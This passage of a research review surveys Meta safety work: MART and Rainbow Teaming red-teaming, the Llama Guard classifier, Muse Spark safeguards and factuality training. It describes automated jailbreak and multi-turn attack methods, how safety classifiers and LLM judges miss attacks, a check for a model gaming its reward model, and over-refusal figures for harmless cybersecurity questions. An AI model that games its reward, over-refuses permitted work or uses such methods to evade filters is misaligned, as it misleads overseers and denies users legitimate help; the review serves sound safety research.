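On the team's own test prompts, the violation rate fell from 31.4% before MART to 15.4% after the first round, then to 10.1%, 5.9% and 4.8% over the next three. This is the 84.7% reduction reported in the abstract, and about 60% of it came in the first round. On a separate set of 2,312 adversarial prompts from Anthropic, the rate fell from 26.7% to 6.9%.

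The adversarial model's new prompts drew unsafe answers 29.7% of the time in round one and 31.9% in round two, but only 10.2% in round four. By then it was finding too few weaknesses to supply another round, so the team stopped. Retraining it still helped, as a version that only prompted a fixed model for new attacks drew the fewest unsafe answers of all the methods tested. Another method, which adds an optimised string of ungrammatical text to a harmful request, was the most effective at first but became less effective once the target model had been retrained.

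Helpfulness held up fairly well. The fourth-round model scored 3% to 4% lower than the first-round model on 480 ordinary prompts and about the same on AlpacaEval, a public set of 805 prompts. All these scores came from the helpfulness reward model, and human judges checked only safety.

### How much of the 84.7% is real

The safety reward model both selected the training answers and measured the result. A target model could therefore improve its score by learning what the reward model likes, without becoming much safer. To check for this, Ge and colleagues asked human annotators to judge the answers too. On the team's own test prompts, the violation rates were:

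| Model | Reward model | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA before MART | 31.4% | 17.2% |
| LLaMA after MART | 4.8% | 8.0% |
| ChatGPT | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4 | 2.7% | 5.6% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 2.1% | 4.2% |

Human judges put the reduction at 53.7%, which is the better figure to use. The reward model's scores were too harsh for the original model and too generous for the improved one. There is little sign that MART's model had learned to exploit the reward model, although that would be expected to produce the same pattern, because the scores were also too generous for ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had not trained against it. The reward model and the human judges also ranked all five models in the same order, on these prompts and on Anthropic's.

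MART reports in its abstract that its model's safety is comparable to that of models with extensive human red teaming. This slightly overstates the result, since human judges found almost twice as many unsafe answers from MART's model as from Llama 2-Chat. MART also saved less human work than the figure of 2,400 prompts suggests, because it used reward models that Meta had trained on more than a million human comparisons. A team without such models would have to find or build its own.

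### Conversations and other languages

MART tests one prompt and one answer at a time, but users can build up to a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent. In Meta's earlier evaluation for *Llama 2*, conversations tended to draw more unsafe answers than single prompts across the models tested. Mao and his co-authors left this problem for future work.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, extended this adversarial training to conversations of up to five turns. Their adversarial model reasons about the conversation so far before writing its next message. To train the target model, MART's reward models score each answer by itself, whereas MTSA scores it by how the rest of the conversation turns out, so a harmless-looking reply that leads to trouble three turns later gets a low score.

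The team also ran MART on the same models for comparison. These are the results for Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, after three rounds. Lower is better except in the last row.

| Test | Before training | MART | MTSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with MTSA's adversarial model | 74.50 | 48.50 | 23.50 |
| CoSafe, a set of risky conversations | 41.20 | 26.78 | 18.78 |
| BeaverTails, single risky prompts | 24.50 | 15.50 | 11.50 |
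| AlpacaEval, helpfulness | 78.35 | 74.81 | 77.45 |

The first row favours MTSA, whose target model had trained against the same line of attackers. CoSafe is a fairer test, and MTSA still does clearly better on it. MART's single-turn training carried over to conversations, removing about a third of the unsafe answers on CoSafe, but it reduced helpfulness more than it had in the original experiments. A model of this size may be less able to be both safe and helpful.

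Language is another gap. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025), Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues at Amazon found up to 195% more safety failures in multi-turn non-English conversations than in single-turn English tests. Because both the language and the number of turns changed, the increase can't be attributed to language alone.

### Training on checked answers: FenCE and HALT

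Mao also worked on two papers that apply a similar method to factual accuracy. The researchers let a model answer, check its answers, and train it on the ones that pass. Both teams had to choose their training facts carefully. If LIMA's hypothesis is right, fine-tuning adds little knowledge, and a model trained to state facts it has barely learned may learn to guess.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues built the fact-checking model FenCE from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model (*Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, preprint 2024, ACL conference 2025). On a benchmark of ten fact-checking datasets, FenCE reached 74.7% accuracy, close to GPT-4's 75.3%.

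To train a chatbot, the team has it write several answers, splits them into single claims, and uses FenCE to check each claim against documents from a search engine and other sources. When a claim is false, the team asks the chatbot whether it is true, without showing it any documents. If the chatbot answers "unknown", the team deletes the claim. Otherwise the chatbot corrects it. FenCE then scores the original and revised answers, and the team trains the chatbot on the best ones and on pairs of better and worse answers.

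On FActScore, a test in which models write short biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 38.57% to 55.43% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and from 50.96% to 65.41% for Llama 3. The Llama 3 model also gave more correct facts per answer, up from 17.8 to 20.4, while its errors fell from 17.2 to 10.8. Correcting every false claim, instead of deleting obscure ones, still gave 64.37%, so deletion mattered less than the reasoning behind it would suggest. The test had only 100 prompts, and the team used the same search tools for training and evaluation, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

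*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025), which Mao co-wrote, goes further and trains a model to leave out what it is unsure of. The pre-trained model first answers a question, and a larger Llama model checks the answer against a reference. The team deletes false statements from biographies, but cuts mathematical solutions at the first error, because an error invalidates the steps after it, and adds "Unsure from here". The team then trains the model on the edited answers. To make the model more cautious, the team samples several answers to each question and builds the training example from one of the weaker ones.

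The method raises correctness, the share of what the model says that is right, but lowers completeness, the share of the wanted content that the model gets right. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on biographies, mathematics, medicine and code, correctness rose from 51% to 87%, while completeness fell to 53% of the level that ordinary fine-tuning achieved. The paper gives the absolute figure for completeness as 51% in one place and 25% in another. The 25% fits better with the other numbers, since it would put completeness under ordinary fine-tuning at about 47%.

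On that reading, if a full set of answers needs 100 statements, the ordinary model gives roughly 47 correct and 45 wrong, and HALT gives 25 correct and 4 wrong. Most people would choose HALT for a question about drug doses, but the ordinary model may be more useful for a first draft of code, because a programmer can test it. The team also tried a version that keeps the doubtful parts but marks them as uncertain to warn readers of likely errors. It preserved about as much correct content as ordinary fine-tuning.

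## Filtering and testing: Llama Guard and Rainbow Teaming

In December 2023, a month after MART, Meta released Llama Guard, a safety classifier that labels a user's message or a chatbot's answer as safe or unsafe. Unlike MART and HALT, which retrain the chatbot, Llama Guard is a separate model that checks messages without changing the chatbot. A developer can run it on each question before the chatbot receives it and on each answer before the user sees it, and block whatever it flags.

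Mao is sixth of the paper's eleven authors, which suggests that he contributed to the project but didn't lead it. Madian Khabsa, his regular co-author since UniPELT, is last.

Websites already had tools for moderating comments, such as Google's Perspective API. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) gave several reasons for not reusing them. Developers couldn't change the rules these tools enforced, and couldn't fine-tune the tools because they were available only as online services. The tools also applied the same standard to users and chatbots, although users mostly ask for information and chatbots mostly supply it. Meta made Llama Guard free to download as part of Purple Llama, a collection of safety tools for developers building on its open models (*Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development*, Meta, 2023).

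### How a language model becomes a classifier

Llama Guard is a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the smallest in that series, which the team chose to keep running costs down. It still works by predicting the next word, but its input is now a form with four parts:

1. A numbered list of harm categories, with a description of what each one covers.
2. An instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's.
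3. The conversation.
4. The required format of the verdict.

Llama Guard's output must begin with "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories. The original list has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning.

In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard should output "safe" when instructed to assess the user, since the question only seeks information, and "unsafe" with the code for criminal planning when instructed to assess the chatbot.

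Developers can also use the probability that the model's first word will be "unsafe". If that probability is 0.3, an app for children might block the message, while a writing tool for novelists might let it through.

Because the list of categories is part of the input, a developer can edit it without retraining the model. The developer of a homework helper could add a gambling category, for example. Llama Guard therefore has to follow whatever list it is given, so the team varied the list during training. In some examples they removed categories that the text didn't violate, and in others they removed every category that it did violate and changed the correct label to "safe". The advice about the tiger, for instance, counts as safe when criminal planning is off the list. The team also shuffled the category numbers so that the model couldn't memorise which category each number stood for.

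### Training data and test results

The team took opening messages from a public set of conversations collected by Anthropic and had a Llama model write answers, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team then labelled 13,997 pairs of messages and answers. The team used three quarters of the pairs for training and the rest for testing. The pairs included 3,915 messages about criminal planning but only 89 about self-harm, which leaves about two dozen self-harm messages in the test set.

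A classifier can miss unsafe messages or flag harmless ones. Suppose 20 of 100 messages are unsafe, and a filter flags 25, of which 18 are unsafe. Its recall, the share of unsafe messages it catches, is 18 of 20, or 90%. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, is 18 of 25, or 72%. A stricter cutoff usually raises recall and lowers precision. The paper's main metric, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises this trade-off across all cutoffs in one number, with 1 being a perfect score.

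| Test | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation tool | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's test set, user messages | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's test set, chatbot answers | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation data | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard's large lead on Meta's test set is the least informative result, because it had trained on the same categories and on labels from the same people, while Perspective, for instance, has no category for weapons. GPT-4 was more competitive there. With no special training, it caught 94.7% of unsafe user messages, compared with Llama Guard's 86.4%, but it also flagged more harmless ones (its precision was 71.7%, against Llama Guard's 88.0%).

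The other two tests are fairer to the competing tools. On OpenAI's data, 1,680 messages labelled under OpenAI's rules, Llama Guard scored almost as high as OpenAI's tool, which was built for those rules. Adding two to four examples per category to its input raised Llama Guard's score to 0.872, slightly above that of OpenAI's tool. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots, Llama Guard scored highest, though its score of 0.626 means it still made many mistakes.

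These results are weaker evidence that the model can follow a new list. With its original six categories, Llama Guard already scored 0.837 on OpenAI's data, and switching to OpenAI's categories added only 0.010. Most of its score seems to have come from a general ability to recognize harmful content. The evidence that further training can adapt the model is stronger. After fine-tuning on a fifth of the ToxicChat training data, Llama Guard performed about as well as plain Llama 2 fine-tuned on all of it.

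Inan and colleagues list several limits of Llama Guard. It can misjudge messages that require knowledge it lacks. Its labelled examples are all in English and don't cover every part of the policy. It can produce unsafe text if someone uses it as a chatbot, because it wasn't trained for safety in that role. It may also be open to prompt injection, in which a model treats text inside a conversation as a new instruction. The chatbot it filters is also a language model, so both can have this weakness.

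### Later versions and newer rivals

Meta kept updating Llama Guard as it released new Llama models. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes the second and third versions, and Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) extended Llama Guard to images in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*. Mao did not co-write that paper, but Jianfeng Chi and Kartikeya Upasani, two of his co-authors on the original, did. Meta released the fourth version in April 2025 alongside tools against prompt injection and insecure code, SecurityWeek reported.

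| Version | Release | Based on | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Six categories, English only |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2024 | Llama 3, 8 billion | Categories aligned with those of MLCommons, an industry group that sets AI benchmarks |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Eight languages |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | September 2024 | Llama 3.2-Vision | Images together with text |
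| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, cut down to 12 billion | One model for text and multiple images |

Llama Guard's basic form has barely changed. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, which still lists Llama Guard 4 as the company's latest safeguard model, gives a template with the same four parts. The default list now has 14 categories, including defamation, privacy and false information about how to vote, and developers can still rewrite it.

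In Meta's own tests, the newest version, Llama Guard 4, caught only 69% of unsafe English answers and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones, according to the model card on NVIDIA's site. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 61%, eight points higher than Llama Guard 3's.

Outside tests in *RealGuard* (2026) showed no such improvement. On user requests, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 65.5, compared with 68.8 for Llama Guard 3 and 82.8 for the paper's own classifier. The gap on chatbot answers was similar. The RealGuard team had an interest in beating older tools, and a classifier trained on one definition of harm scores lower when a test uses another. But a gap of 14 to 17 points is large, and CoLaGuard, another recent classifier, scored 79.4 on requests.

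Larger versions of Llama Guard aren't always better. *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) compared five Llama Guard models on 100 adversarial prompts about software security. The version of Llama Guard 3 with only 1 billion parameters detected the most, at 76%. With so few prompts, small differences between models mean little, and the test covers security weaknesses more than the harms on Meta's list.

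Llama Guard's main idea is still in use, though the model has lost its lead. In August 2026 the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a classifier with 3 billion parameters. The developer writes a rule as a yes-or-no question, and the probability of "yes" is the score. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* contrasts this with classifiers that have a fixed list of harms built in. Llama Guard had already moved the list into the input in 2023, but it was trained on only six categories. Mistral trained Shieldstral on pairs of easily confused rules, with texts that broke only one of the two, so the model had to use the exact wording. This directly addresses the weakness in Llama Guard's results on OpenAI's data.

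### Safety measures for Muse Spark

*Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reported the launch of Meta's newest family of models on 8 April. Muse Spark runs the Meta AI assistant. Unlike Llama, it was available at launch only through Meta's own products, so Meta could decide which safeguards to apply when people used it.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found that Muse Spark without safeguards probably reached the company's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons, meaning that it could substantially help someone carry out an attack. Meta added several layers of protection and judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower". The layers include refusals of dangerous requests, systems that detect and deter repeated misuse, and monitoring of users' behaviour over longer periods, which can reveal patterns that a filter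 checking one conversation would miss.

Llama Guard does not appear in the report's summary, and Meta withholds some details of its safeguards to avoid weakening them. Meta credits the report to teams instead of individuals, so it is unclear whether Mao took part.

Meta tested both the model alone and the finished product, which gives a rough idea of the extra layers' drawbacks. Muse Spark alone refused 11.0% of harmless cybersecurity questions. Meta AI's default mode refused 30.3%, and its slower "thinking" mode 17.6%. On a separate test of cybersecurity misuse, the success rate of attacks fell only from 9.0% to 8.2%. That reduction does not seem to justify the extra refusals in cybersecurity, although some of the layers guard against other dangers. On a broader set of harmless prompts, the default mode refused less often than the model alone, 5.1% compared with 8.0%.

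Meta AI refused 98.0% of requests in one test of dangerous biology, compared with 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The comparison favours Meta, which tested its own finished product but reached the rival models through developer interfaces, without any extra filters in their consumer apps. An attacker who adapted over several messages succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude. MART had left this kind of attack for later work.

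Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) found that the next version was also "high risk" before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them.

### Rainbow Teaming: searching for many kinds of failure

Filters and safety-trained models need good tests to reveal their weaknesses. Automatic red teaming can keep finding variations of the same weakness, because a program rewarded for success tends to repeat what works. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) presents a search that must find different weaknesses. Mao is seventh of twelve authors, and the first three contributed equally, so this was mainly other people's project.

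The team also applied the method to trivia, which shows how it works without harmful content. The program keeps a grid in which each cell stands for one kind of question, defined by topic, question word and length. It takes a question from one cell, rewrites it to fit another, and keeps the new version if it is better at making the model answer wrongly. The program compares a short "who" question about music only with other short "who" questions about music, so one very effective question can't fill the grid. For safety testing, the grid has 100 cells covering different kinds of harm and request.

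The defensive experiment used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Fifteen searches produced 1,500 adversarial prompts. The team set aside 300 for testing and had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model write refusals to the other 1,200. The team then fine-tuned the smaller model on those refusals.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate on the 300 test prompts, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
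| The same, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| Violation rate after a new search against each model | 92% | 39% |
| Helpfulness, scored by a reward model | 0.518 | 0.513 |
| School mathematics problems solved | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| General knowledge questions answered correctly | 41.2% | 40.5% |

The 39% is the most useful figure for judging the model's safety. The 300 test prompts came from the same kind of search as the training prompts, against the same model, so the two sets were probably similar. The new search could look for weaknesses that remained after fine-tuning, and it still found them in about four out of ten cells. Fine-tuning on 1,200 examples that nobody had to write by hand made the model much safer, but not nearly as safe as one might conclude from the 0.3% figure. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of searching and fine-tuning to help. The training also helped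 against one other automatic attack method, whose success rate fell from 14% to zero.

Helpfulness dropped only slightly on the measures the team used. The drop may come from training only on adversarial prompts, and the team suggested mixing in ordinary requests. But none of the measures in the table covers false refusals. A model trained on 1,200 refusals could easily become too cautious about harmless questions that sound dangerous, as Llama 2 did when Meta added more safety data.

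### When one model judges another

In the Rainbow Teaming paper's example grid, the colour of each cell shows Llama Guard's confidence score that the model's answer was unsafe. These scores also steered the search towards cells where it had found little so far. A different model, a version of Llama 2, selected which prompts to keep.

A classifier can judge thousands of answers, but its mistakes distort the measured safety of the model being tested. The team checked this on 100 answers. Llama Guard agreed with human judges 78% of the time and GPT-4 81%, nearly as often as the humans agreed with each other (83%). A judge that disagrees with people this often can't reliably tell a violation rate of 0.7% from one of 2% or 3%. But the fall from 95% is much too large to be a judging error, especially as plain refusals are easy to recognise.

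Systematic errors are more worrying because adding test prompts doesn't average them out. In the team's cybersecurity tests, an automatic judge marked every prompt for four models as a successful attack, while human experts put the success rates between 80% and 94%. MART's improvement had also been much smaller in human ratings than in its reward model's scores. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that language models used as judges don't reliably measure resistance to attacks.

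Rainbow Teaming's list of harms also builds on Llama Guard's. If a kind of harm is missing from both, the search won't cover it and the classifier won't flag it. The team added GPT-4 as a second judge, which helps with flagging such harms but doesn't widen the search. Human testers who don't work from the list are a better check.

### Changing what a model knows

The July 2026 tutorial Mao helped organise covered knowledge control, which changes the model itself without retraining it from scratch. According to Liu and colleagues, the case studies included protecting privacy, reducing bias and correcting facts, in models that handle text and images.

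If a model has memorised someone's home address, an outside filter can block answers that contain it, but a user who gets around the filter can still get the address. Knowledge control tries to change the model so that it no longer produces the address. This matters more for open models like Llama, because anyone who downloads one can run it without Llama Guard. But knowledge in a neural network has no clear boundaries, so removing one fact may damage others, and the model may still produce the removed fact when someone asks differently. Filters are easier to test, update and switch off, so a company that controls its own product has good reason to use both filters and knowledge control.

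In the tutorial abstract, nine co-authors call control over models' knowledge and behaviour critical as the models' use spreads in sensitive settings. This is a joint statement about a research problem, and Mao himself has said very little in public about safety. His Underline page lists nine conference presentations, all on technical subjects, and his Hugging Face profile lists papers but no interests. He has no known interview, talk or post giving a view on AI risk or how governments should regulate AI, and his work on safety tools is not enough to infer one.
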